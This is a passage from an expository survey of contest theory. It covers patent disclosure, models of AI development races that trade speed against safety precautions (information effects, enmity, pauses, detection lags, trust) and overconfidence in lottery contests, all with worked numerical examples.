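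Without an organiser, firms must choose whether to reveal their own discoveries, and large prizes discourage this too. In Kim and Poggi's model, a firm can patent the new technology and license it to its rival. Patenting earns a fee, but it also reveals the discovery, so the rival stops researching and falls back on the old method. This makes the rival a stronger competitor if it refuses the licence, which lowers the fee it will pay. If the law always lets a firm keep using a technology it discovered independently before the patent, firms in the two-stage example share every discovery only if the prize is less than 5.2 times the expected cost of developing the product with the old method. Above that level, a firm that makes the discovery gains more by keeping it secret while its rival goes on searching for it.

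## How knowledge of rivals changes the choice between speed and safety

In the races described so far, rushing cost money or left an invention less finished. Some technologies can also cause a disaster that harms every competitor, and a team can often move faster by taking fewer precautions. With these technologies, knowing more about rivals may change how careful a team is as well as how hard it works.

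### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model also fits any other race where precautions slow a team down and arriving first matters a great deal. Most later models of the choice between speed and safety start from it.

Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ and is independent of the other teams' capabilities. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

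c − s

The team with the highest score wins and uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. At μ = 2, the largest possible difference in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

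Teams compete by cutting safety, as participants in other contests compete by exerting effort. But a team that cuts safety and loses has given up nothing, because nobody uses its technology.

### Equilibrium safety in the three information cases

Take two teams, and start with no information, where neither team knows any capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety s, and each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, it overtakes the other only when the other was ahead by less than ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or e·s. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the half of races that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

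e · s/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e)

If this is above 1, both teams choose complete safety.

With private information, each team knows its own capability and follows a plan s(c). The stronger team wins, so a team with capability c wins with probability c/μ. If a rival's capability is higher by one unit, its score is higher by only 1 − s′(c), because it spends part of the advantage on precautions. A cut of ε therefore overtakes rivals who are stronger by up to ε/(1 − s′(c)). Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

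e · s(c) = c · (1 − s′(c))

A team with capability c chooses a safety level of s(c) = c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams. Weak teams cut safety the most because they rarely win, and so rarely suffer the consequences of their cuts.

With public information, only the gap Δ between the two capabilities matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The follower's payoff is then about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile if e·s is greater than Δ, so the leader can choose a safety of up to Δ/e without being overtaken, again capped at 1. The leader's safety therefore rises with the gap, from almost none when it is barely ahead to the maximum when it is far ahead.

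Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the disaster risk. With no information it is 1 − μ/(2e), or zero once μ reaches 2e. For the other two cases, when μ is large enough for some teams to choose complete safety, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues simplify to

private: (1 + e)²/(3μ²), if μ is at least 1 + e

public: e/μ − e²/(3μ²), if μ is at least e

| Enmity e | μ | No information | Private | Public |
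|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information raises the danger, and that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. At e = 1 and μ = 2, risk rises from 0% to 33% when each team learns its own capability (private information), and from 33% to 42% when it also learns its rival's (public information). About four fifths of the increase therefore comes from teams learning their own capability. Only the step from private to public information isolates the effect of knowing a rival's capability, and at e = 0.5 and μ = 1 that step makes the race safer.

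Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were nearly ignorant of their own teams' capability, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. That kind of ignorance tends to disappear as a technology gets closer.

### Why an unknown head start protects safety

Capability works like a head start in this model, because it adds to a team's score no matter what the team does. If two teams know they are equally capable, even the smallest cut in safety guarantees a win, so each undercuts the other until no safety is left. If neither knows who is ahead, the same cut usually doesn't change who wins. At μ = 2, giving up 10 percentage points of safety raises a team's chance of winning by only about 5 percentage points.

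As shown earlier, total effort in the plain all-pay contest, which has no head start, is highest when players don't know their own values for the prize. Hiding values makes those players alike, whereas hiding capabilities in the race leaves the teams as different as before and only stops them from seeing the difference. We therefore can't apply results about total effort to safety without checking what the uncertainty is about.

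### When hiding capabilities from rivals makes the race safer

At e = 1, private and public information would be equally safe if safety had no upper limit. With private information, a winner's safety is half its capability. The winner's capability averages 2μ/3, so its safety averages μ/3. With public information, safety equals the gap, which also averages μ/3. (The equality is the same one that Morath and Münster found for players' net gains in all-pay auctions.)

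The two cases differ because safety has an upper limit. A team that is ahead by 1.5 can't be more than completely safe, so the last 0.5 of its lead is wasted and can't offset the low safety in races where the teams are almost level. At μ = 2, a quarter of all gaps are larger than 1, and this waste accounts for the whole difference between 33% and 42%. With private information, no capability is wasted at μ = 2, because even the strongest possible team only just reaches complete safety.

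Lower enmity strengthens the case for public information. Halving enmity, e, from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety a leader can maintain at any gap, since the follower has less reason to overtake. With private information, the same change raises a team's safety by only a third, from c/2 to c/1.5.

Public information is the riskier case when e/μ − e²/(3μ²) is greater than (1 + e)²/(3μ²). Multiplying both sides by 3μ² and rearranging gives

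μ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e)

This holds when μ is at least 1 + e. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) prints the condition with (1 + e) cubed, which must be a slip. At e = 1, the cubed version would make public information safer for any μ below 3, but at μ = 2 the risk is 42% with public information and 33% without it.

When e is above about 0.62, the formula gives a value below 1 + e. Public information is then riskier for every μ from 1 + e upwards, and the switch happens at a lower μ, where the private risk is 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)). Solving both ranges gives these thresholds:

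| Enmity e | Public information is riskier when μ is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.07 |
| 0.25 | 2.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Uncertainty about rivals makes teams cut fewer corners on safety when the rivalry is bitter and the race depends mainly on capability, but more when the rivalry is milder and a team can win by skimping on precautions.

The difference can become large when capability matters a lot. With private information, a disaster requires a weak winner, so both teams must be weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². With public information, the second team only has to be close behind the first, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ. In the earlier table, raising μ from 2 to 4 at e = 1 cuts the risk to a quarter with private information but only to about half with public information.

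Adding competitors usually raises the risk. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 0% to 60% with no information, from 56% to 72% with private information and from 42% to 67% with public information. At μ = 6, however, the same change lowers the risk with private information from 2.1% to 0.5%, because five teams are very unlikely to all be weak. The risk with public information still rises, from 8% to 19%, because the top two teams are usually closer together when there are five.

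### When luck also decides the winner

The highest score always wins in this model. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the two-team version, with states racing for a dangerous military technology. If the two scores are k and l, the first state wins with probability

exp(m·k) / (exp(m·k) + exp(m·l))

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 60% chance of winning at m = 4, 67% at m = 7 and more than 99% at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one in Armstrong and colleagues. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low decisiveness with new fields, where researchers must search through many ideas, and high decisiveness with improvements to a technology that already works.

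Publishing capabilities has two opposite effects here. States may learn that they are close, and then both cut precautions. For two equal states, cutting safety by ε raises the chance of winning by m·ε/4 and costs ε half the time, so each chooses

s = 2/(m·e)

With e = 0.9, two states that learn they are equal each choose a safety level of 0.56 at m = 4 and 0.32 at m = 7. If they learn instead that they are far apart, the leader has little to fear. At m = 4 and a gap of 0.96, the leader takes every precaution and wins about 81% of the time. The follower's safety level is only 0.41, but it usually loses, so the disaster risk is about 11%, compared with 44% for two equal states.

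Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the balance between these effects depends on decisiveness. In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, an earlier draft of their paper, gives expected safety on each side of this threshold. The private and public risks in the first two rows below come from those figures, and the rest of the table comes from the formulas.

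| Decisiveness m | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| Without limit | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

The last row is a tie because μ = 1.44 happens to be the threshold for e = 0.9. In this example, public information is noticeably riskier only at intermediate levels of decisiveness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the switch by how quickly states respond to luck. When two states know they are nearly level, cutting safety changes their odds of winning a lot if m is high but much less if m is lower, so both quickly become safer as m falls. States that know only their own capability can't tell whether they are level or one is too far behind to win, so they adjust more slowly.

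But the private figures come from a formula that calculates a state's chance of winning from the gap in capabilities, while the logistic rule uses the gap in scores. The gap in scores is smaller because stronger states spend part of their advantage on safety, so the formula understates the role of luck and overstates how much states cut safety. Solving the private case numerically with the gap in scores gives a risk of roughly 23% at m = 4 and 37% at m = 7. Both are below the public figures, so the switch disappears and the example doesn't support the claim that luck makes disclosure safer.

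Other values of μ and e may still produce a switch. Disclosure has both effects whether or not they do, and the table of thresholds shows that either effect can be stronger even without luck.

The case with no information is still the safest under the corrected figures. *Information Hazards in AI Races* compares this case with the public-information case by plotting the difference for selected values of e and μ, but does not prove the result in general.

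### When the loser's precautions matter too

A losing team may also cause a disaster, for example through its own tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore define overall safety as a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's. Setting γ = 1 gives the original model, and γ = 0.5 weights both equally.

With no information, equilibrium safety is the earlier value multiplied by

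γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)

At γ = 0.5 and e = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.55, and disaster risk in the example above with m = 5 rises from 1% to 46%. Only half of the protection from a state's precautions now applies when it wins. The other half applies when its rival wins, an outcome the state values at only 0.1.

When states know their own capabilities, the danger also grows because the loser's choice of precautions now affects the risk, and the loser is usually the weaker state, which tends to take fewer. For γ between 0.5 and 1, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises in all three information cases as the loser's share grows. Hiding or publishing capabilities doesn't remove this problem, since each state bears only part of the harm from its own carelessness.

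### Teams that resemble each other

The model draws each team's capability independently, but real competitors often hire from the same pool, read the same papers and buy the same equipment. A team that finds the work easy should therefore expect its rivals to find it easy too.

Suppose each team's capability is the sum of a part that both teams share and a part of its own, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to w. The shared part raises both scores equally, so it can't affect who wins. With no information, equilibrium safety is then w/(2e), however uncertain the shared part is. If e = 1 and w = 0.5, teams with no information choose a safety of 0.25, and the disaster risk is 75%. With public information, the risk is 83%.

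Uncertainty about how hard a technology will be to build is mostly uncertainty about difficulties that all teams share, so it gives less protection than the ignorance that Armstrong and colleagues describe, unless the difficulty also depends on each team's chosen approach.

### Enmity that rivals misjudge or change

Every team in the model also knows its rival's enmity (e), which is how much the rival minds losing. Suppose instead that a leader ahead by 0.4 believes the follower's enmity is 0.5 when it is really 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, expecting the follower to accept defeat. But the follower gains by overtaking at a safety level just below 0.4, which raises the disaster risk from 20% to about 60%. Publishing capabilities is therefore not enough to make a leader's caution safe if the leader misjudges the follower's enmity.

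Fear of disaster has the same effect as lower enmity. If a disaster is worth −C instead of 0, rescaling the payoffs gives the original model with enmity e/(1 + C). Rivals with e = 1 who consider disaster as bad as victory is good (C = 1) therefore behave as if e were 0.5. At μ = 1, this reduction makes public information clearly better than private information, whereas the two are equally good at e = 1.

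In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. Each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is harmful enough compared with the benefit of winning, each state prefers to pause even if the other races. If catastrophe is less harmful, both may prefer a joint pause but race because neither trusts the other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races.

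Racing is most likely when the two states are nearly level, as in the earlier models with public information. Roussel and colleagues also find that moderate uncertainty about whether the technology will turn a lead into victory widens the conditions under which pausing is rational. Both states know the size of the lead, so the result does not show what happens when states hide their capabilities.

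Firms can also reduce enmity through a shared pledge. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by every competitor to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing the race then matters less, because the winner keeps less and some of its profits go to causes the loser also values.

Suppose the pledge is half the prize, e is 1, and firms regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls to 0.625 under Bova and colleagues' formulas. With two firms, public information and μ = 2, disaster risk falls from 42% to 28%. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.40, because the added safety is worth more than the lost profits. Bova and colleagues found that firms that have learned each other's capabilities rarely want to withdraw from such a pledge.

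### A single choice of safety

Each team in these models chooses its level of safety once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a real race might reach the same outcome gradually, with each team lowering its safety a little in response to the others. Teams would have to see each other's precautions to do this. But when each team knows only its own capability, its safety rises with that capability, so a rival that could see its precautions could infer its capability, and capabilities would not stay private for long.

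Emery-Xu and colleagues list further limits of modeling the contest as a single choice. States in the model cannot decide to reveal their capabilities or spy on each other, and decisiveness stays fixed, although it plausibly rises as research matures. States also can't make agreements that depend on each other's conduct, and secrecy may do more harm where such agreements are possible than in a single choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms change speed at any time and found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

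In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also model a single choice, in which each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people.) But they study the number of firms and their resources. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives is higher.

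When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but whether this also raises the risk depends on if the number of firms is above or below that critical level.

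The same article describes how firms could make the race safer without outside help. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. This depends on rivals knowing what the firm has chosen, which they may not learn even if they know exactly how capable it is.

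## Stopping a dangerous race when a rival's stop is seen late or not trusted

Firms that choose their precautions only once don't need to know whether a rival later slows down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that develop a dangerous technology until each decides to stop. They open with remarks from Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

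In the model, both firms advance at the same fixed speed, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have built. The firms are equally strong and know it, so the only things a firm may not know are whether its rival has stopped and whether it ever would.

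### Where the race ends when stops are visible

Suppose each year of a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 50%, and each year of its rival's development lowers it at a rate of 25%. The disaster rate starts at 0.1 per year and doubles with every year of development.

If a firm continues after its rival has stopped, it raises all its future profits at a rate of 0.5 per year but risks losing them at the disaster rate. It should therefore stop when the disaster rate reaches 0.5, after 2.3 years.

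If both firms are still racing at that point, either can end the race by stopping, because the other will see this and stop too. Continuing would not be worthwhile even if the rival's technology stayed where it was, and it is even less so if the rival also advances. Both firms therefore stop by then. With other profit functions, one firm may stop earlier and let the other continue alone for a while, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the technology never passes this threshold.

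Stopping at the threshold is still too late for the firms themselves. When both advance together, each firm's profit grows at a rate of only 0.25, so under a binding agreement they would stop when the disaster rate reached 0.25, after 1.3 years. The chance of disaster would then be 19%, compared with 44% at the threshold.

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stop. In the example, this is true only when the disaster rate is between 0.25 and 0.5. Above 0.5, a firm wants to stop if its rival stops, but it lacks assurance that the rival will.

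### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random detection lag, which averages 1/ω years. Until then, it cannot tell whether the rival is still racing or has already stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a race that has already passed the threshold. The discount rate r is 0.1 and the disaster rate λ is constant at 1, so a disaster comes after one year of racing on average. A firm's own development raises its profit at the rate α = 0.5, and its rival's lowers it at the rate β = 0.25. (The paper also asks that r exceed α − β. These values don't satisfy that condition, but payoffs stay finite because λ is high, and the thresholds below don't depend on it.)

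In multiples of a firm's current yearly profit, the possible outcomes are worth:

- both stop now: 1/r = 10
- both race forever: 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1.18
- the firm stops and its rival never does: 1/(r + λ + β) = 0.74

A firm that stops first is exposed in two ways until the rival hears of it. The rival's progress eats into its profits, and the danger continues. If the rival stops on hearing the news, stopping first is worth

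0.74 + (10 − 0.74) · ω/(ω + 1.35)

This equals 1.18, the value of racing forever, at ω = 1/15. In general the critical value is rα/(λ − α + β).

| Average detection lag | Stopping first | Going on until news of the rival's stop arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| 15 years | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 1 month | 9.06 | 9.60 |

The last column applies to a firm whose rival has just stopped.

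If a firm takes more than 15 years on average to learn that its rival has stopped, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. Neither firm gains by stopping first, because the disaster would probably come before the rival found out. There is also an equilibrium in which both firms stop today because each expects the other to.

A lag of 15 years is very long when disaster ends the race after one year on average, so in this example a delay in seeing a rival stop is, by itself, a weak reason to race forever. The delay matters more when firms are impatient and development is very profitable. With r = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the critical lag is 16 months.

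When news travels faster than the critical speed, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each would rather stop second than first, as the table shows, so they may hold out against each other in a war of attrition. Unlike in the classic waiting games, the firm that outlasts its rival gains little. It gets only slightly better technology and slightly less exposure, and both advantages shrink as the lag gets shorter. Each further month of joint racing still harms both firms as much as before, so they don't hold out for long.

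Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper limit on the average overrun that holds in every equilibrium. In the example, the limit is about five months if the lag averages a week, and 15 days if it averages a day. If disaster strikes once a year on average, the chance of disaster during the overrun is at most about 34% in the first case and 4% in the second. Actual overruns may be much shorter.

### When a rival might never stop

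So far, each firm has been sure that if it stopped, its rival would stop too on finding out. A real rival might keep going because it thinks the danger is imaginary, or because it answers to a government that wants to win no matter what. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm be one of two types: a rational type with the payoffs above, and a type that never stops. Trust is the odds that a rival is rational, so odds of 0.09 mean a probability of about 8%.

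Two rational firms can end the race by both stopping at an agreed date, or by one stopping first and the other following when it learns of this. The risk is the same either way. A firm that stops when its rival never will gets 0.74 instead of the 1.18 it would get by racing on, a loss of 0.44. The two ways differ in how strongly a firm is tempted to keep racing, and so in how much it must trust its rival before it will stop.

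At an agreed date, the temptation is to keep going until news of the rival's stop arrives. This protects the firm against a rival that never stops. Against a rational rival it is a mistake, because the firm prolongs the danger while it waits for news. That mistake costs 5/(ω + 0.6) on average, if ω is at least 0.25. Stopping on the date is therefore worthwhile if

odds × 5/(ω + 0.6) ≥ 0.44

A firm that considers stopping first, with no date agreed, compares it with racing forever. Stopping first is worthwhile if

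odds × (value of stopping first against a rational rival − 1.18) ≥ 0.44

With an average lag of two years (ω = 0.5), these conditions produce three zones:

- Low trust: if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even when both firms are in fact rational.
- Medium trust: between 9% and 17%, rational firms stop at once in one equilibrium and race forever in another. An agreed date can hold, but nobody will go first without one.
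- High trust: above 17%, stopping first pays, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. The chance that two rational firms never stop is at most the square of the critical odds divided by the actual odds, which is about 4% if each thinks its rival as likely to be rational as not.

Doubt about a rival's willingness to stop is therefore more damaging than a delay in seeing it stop, because enough doubt removes the good equilibrium, while a delay leaves it in place and adds a bad one.

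The same kind of doubt has the opposite effect in an ordinary war of attrition, where a small chance that a rival never quits can make the weaker player concede immediately. Conceding ends that fight and its costs, whereas stopping in a dangerous race against a rival that never stops leaves the danger in place and also gives up profits.

### How faster news can destroy an agreement

Faster detection doesn't necessarily help, because it makes both waiting for confirmation and stopping first more attractive. The table gives the value of each plan at odds of 0.09. The values for the first two plans assume that a rational rival stops on the agreed date, the third that it stops when it hears the news, and the last that it races forever.

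| Average lag | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for news of the rival's stop | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 3 months | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a lag of three years, a firm that waited for confirmation would probably meet disaster first, so it does better to stop on the agreed date and hope its rival does too. With a lag of one year, confirmation comes soon enough to be worth waiting for, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first isn't worthwhile at this lag either, so both race. With a lag of three months, an agreed date still fails, but a firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow before it is too late.

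The first change comes at ω of about 0.43, an average lag of 2.3 years, and the second at about 1.79, an average lag of just under seven months. Between these values, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Even above 1.79, the outcome is far from safe when trust is this low. With a lag of one month, Fudenberg and Koh's formula still gives an upper bound of 38% on the chance that two rational firms race forever.

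These numbers come from one calibration. Solving the same conditions for other odds shows that faster news does harm only within a narrow range of trust, when each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, as news gets faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile before agreed dates fail. Below it, no agreed date could hold at any speed of news, so faster news cannot undo one. If the disaster rate is 0.6 instead of 1, the range becomes 34% to 42%, because racing is less deadly and firms need more trust to give it up. A regulator would therefore need to know how much the firms trusted each other before it could tell whether somewhat faster monitoring would help.

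The model also assumes that the danger ends when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that if a finished technology remained dangerous, firms would respond to how fast the risk was growing, not how high it was. A severe but constant risk would not stop the race, because a firm would face it whether or not it stopped.

### Firms that can pause and resume

Real pauses can be temporary. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach forced the company to pause its model training. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from zero to a maximum of 1 and change it at any time. Safety research, or society's preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the maximum. Disaster threatens only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, so a pause doesn't remove the threat until safety has caught up.

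Firms can avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing exactly as fast as safety does. Keep α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, raise the discount rate to 0.3, and let g be 0.5. Also let the disaster rate be constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety. The outcome then depends on two cut-offs:

- Profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.125 per year when both firms race than when both pace. If the disaster rate is lower than this, racing is worth more to both, and they cannot sustain pacing.
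- A single firm that races instead of pacing adds (1 − g)α = 0.25 per year to the growth of its own profit. If the disaster rate is higher than this, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, so racing regardless of the rival is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the cut-offs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. A firm paces because it expects its rival to pace too, and because breaking away could start a permanent race. Faster safety research lowers both cut-offs, since pacing then sacrifices less growth.

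When one firm is ahead, pacing also requires the leader to let the follower catch up. The leader does this only if safety isn't too far behind. Otherwise it prefers to keep its lead, because pacing would mean waiting too long, in danger and without growing.

All this assumes that each firm sees the other's capability at once. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays inside the firm for a fixed lag L, after which the firm deploys it and the rival sees it. During that time a firm can race while its rival still paces, and so build a hidden lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but if both then go at full speed, the lead remains. The longest lag at which pacing survives depends on the danger:

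| Disaster rate when ahead of safety | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.125 | None |
| 0.13 | 3 months |
| 0.15 | 14 months |
| 0.20 | 4.5 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any |

These figures come from solving Fudenberg and Koh's condition for the example. Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is just high enough to make restraint worthwhile. At higher rates of danger, breaking away is so risky that a firm would not do it even if its rival never found out. Both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

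Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal work. In this model a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. But here each firm is sure that the other is rational, and in the first model faster news did harm only when firms doubted this. It is not known whether such doubts would have the same effect on firms that can pause and resume.

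### Ignorance of strength and ignorance of conduct

In the one-shot safety models, hiding capabilities could make a race safer. Fudenberg and Koh's results don't contradict this, because their firms can't see rivals' actions, rather than rivals' capabilities. A firm benefits from restraint only if its rival notices and responds, and a rival that can't see what the firm is doing can't reward restraint or punish a lack of it.

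In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm's internal capability is hidden from its rival. Both firms start level and have the same top speed, so a firm that learned its rival's capability would learn only how fast the rival had been working, not whether the rival was stronger.

In practice, an evaluator inside a laboratory often learns both whether the laboratory has slowed down and how good its unreleased models are. If the evaluator publishes everything, rivals may learn that they are nearly level, which in the one-shot models can lead them to cut precautions. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a firm learns only that its rival has stopped.

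Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. A tool that confirmed a pause but didn't disclose what the paused system could do would give rivals the information they need to hold back, without telling them how close they are.

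## What happens in theory when a player misjudges its rival

So far, players have been uncertain about their rivals but right about them on average. A player can also act on a mistaken belief, and the effect depends on whether the player is ahead or behind.

In the earlier lottery contest, with a prize of 100 and a unit cost of 1, a player's best response to a rival that spends y is √(100y) − y. Suppose the rival doesn't know about the player's error, so its effort stays the same.

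| Rival's actual effort | Effort the player expects | Best effort | Player's effort | Net gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | 25 | 24 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 36 | 25 | 24 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 36 | 16 | 24 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 81 | 16 | 9 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 24 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 9 | 3.77 |

When a player faces an equal rival, misjudging the rival's strength in either direction slightly lowers the player's effort and barely reduces its payoff, because the best-response curve is flat at its peak. An underdog that underrates its rival works too hard, because it thinks the contest is closer than it is. A favourite that overrates its rival works too hard for the same reason, but an underdog that overrates its rival works too little.

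### Overrating oneself and underrating the rival

A player that overestimates its productivity by 25% could be making either of two mistakes. It may think that a unit of effort costs 0.8 when it costs 1, or it may know the cost but think that each unit of its effort counts as 1.25 units in the contest.

| Rival's effort | Best effort | Effort if the player thinks a unit costs 0.8 | Effort if the player thinks a unit counts as 1.25 |
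|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 18.4 | 14.7 |
| 25 | 25 | 30.9 | 24.7 |
| 64 | 16 | 25.4 | 20.4 |

Against a rival that spends 25, a player making either mistake aims for a performance of 30.9 and expects to spend 24.7 to reach it. A player that is wrong about its costs reaches 30.9 but spends more than it expected. If the player is instead wrong about its effectiveness, it spends 24.7 as planned but reaches a performance of only 24.7.

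This difference explains much of the disagreement between models. Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst (2011), in *Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests*, assumed that an overconfident player underestimates its costs and so works harder. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (the lottery contest and its close relatives), assumed that an overconfident player overestimates the effect of its effort. They argue that leaders and managers usually know the stakes and the effort required but overrate their own prospects.

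In their model, overrating oneself is the same as underrating the rival. If a player thinks its effort x counts λ times over, it puts its chance of winning at

λx / (λx + y) = x / (x + y/λ)

which is also what it would believe if it divided its rival's effort by λ. The two errors differ when overrating oneself means underestimating one's costs. Ando (2004), in *Overconfidence in Economic Contests*, found that players who overestimate their own ability always compete more aggressively, while players who underestimate their rival's ability may not.

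Santos-Pinto and Sekeris found in an earlier version of *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2024) that, for the kind of overconfidence they study, the more overconfident of two equal players works less, and a rise in either player's overconfidence lowers the effort of both. But the less confident player sometimes works less. In *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* (2024), they found that a player with low or high confidence works less than its rival, while one with intermediate confidence works more. For example, if the rival in a lottery contest counts its own effort double, a player works harder than the rival as long as it counts its own effort at between half and double its true value.

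### Overconfidence among many players

With three or more players, the same overconfidence can raise effort. If n equal players all count their own effort λ times over, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris show that each spends

100 · λ(n − 1) / (λ + n − 1)²

| Players | Total effort, λ = 1 (no error) | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 44.4 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 75 | 72 |
| 5 | 80 | 111.1 | 122.4 |

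Effort rises with overconfidence while λ is below n − 1 and falls above it. A player with four equal rivals is an underdog against them combined, and an underdog works harder when it underrates the opposition. With five players, total effort reaches the full value of the prize at a λ of about 1.53, when each player puts its chance of winning at 28% instead of the true 20%. This kind of overconfidence could therefore help explain overspending in contests with many players, but not in contests with two.

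Overconfidence also attracts more players. Suppose each potential entrant could earn 4 elsewhere. Five players enter if they judge themselves correctly, and nine enter if each counts its own effort double. Each of the nine spends 16 and expects a net gain of 4, but loses 4.9 on average. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that higher overconfidence always increases entry in their model, even when it makes the contest more expensive.

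Overconfident players can also drive out rational ones. Five players who count their own effort double spend 111 in total, so a player who judges the contest correctly is better off staying out. If the overconfident players are less able than their rational rivals but think they are equally able, they still work less and win less often than those rivals.

### Errors that the rival knows about

An error that nobody else knows about can only hurt the player that makes it, because the rival behaves as before and the player responds badly. If the rival knows about the error, it changes its own effort, and the player may end up better off.

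Take a favourite whose unit cost is 0.5 against a rival whose cost is 1, and suppose the favourite thinks its cost is 0.4.

| Situation | Favourite's effort | Rival's effort | Favourite's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 44.4 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| Error that the rival doesn't know about | 52.3 | 22.2 | 44.0 |
| Error that the rival knows about | 51.0 | 20.4 | 45.9 |

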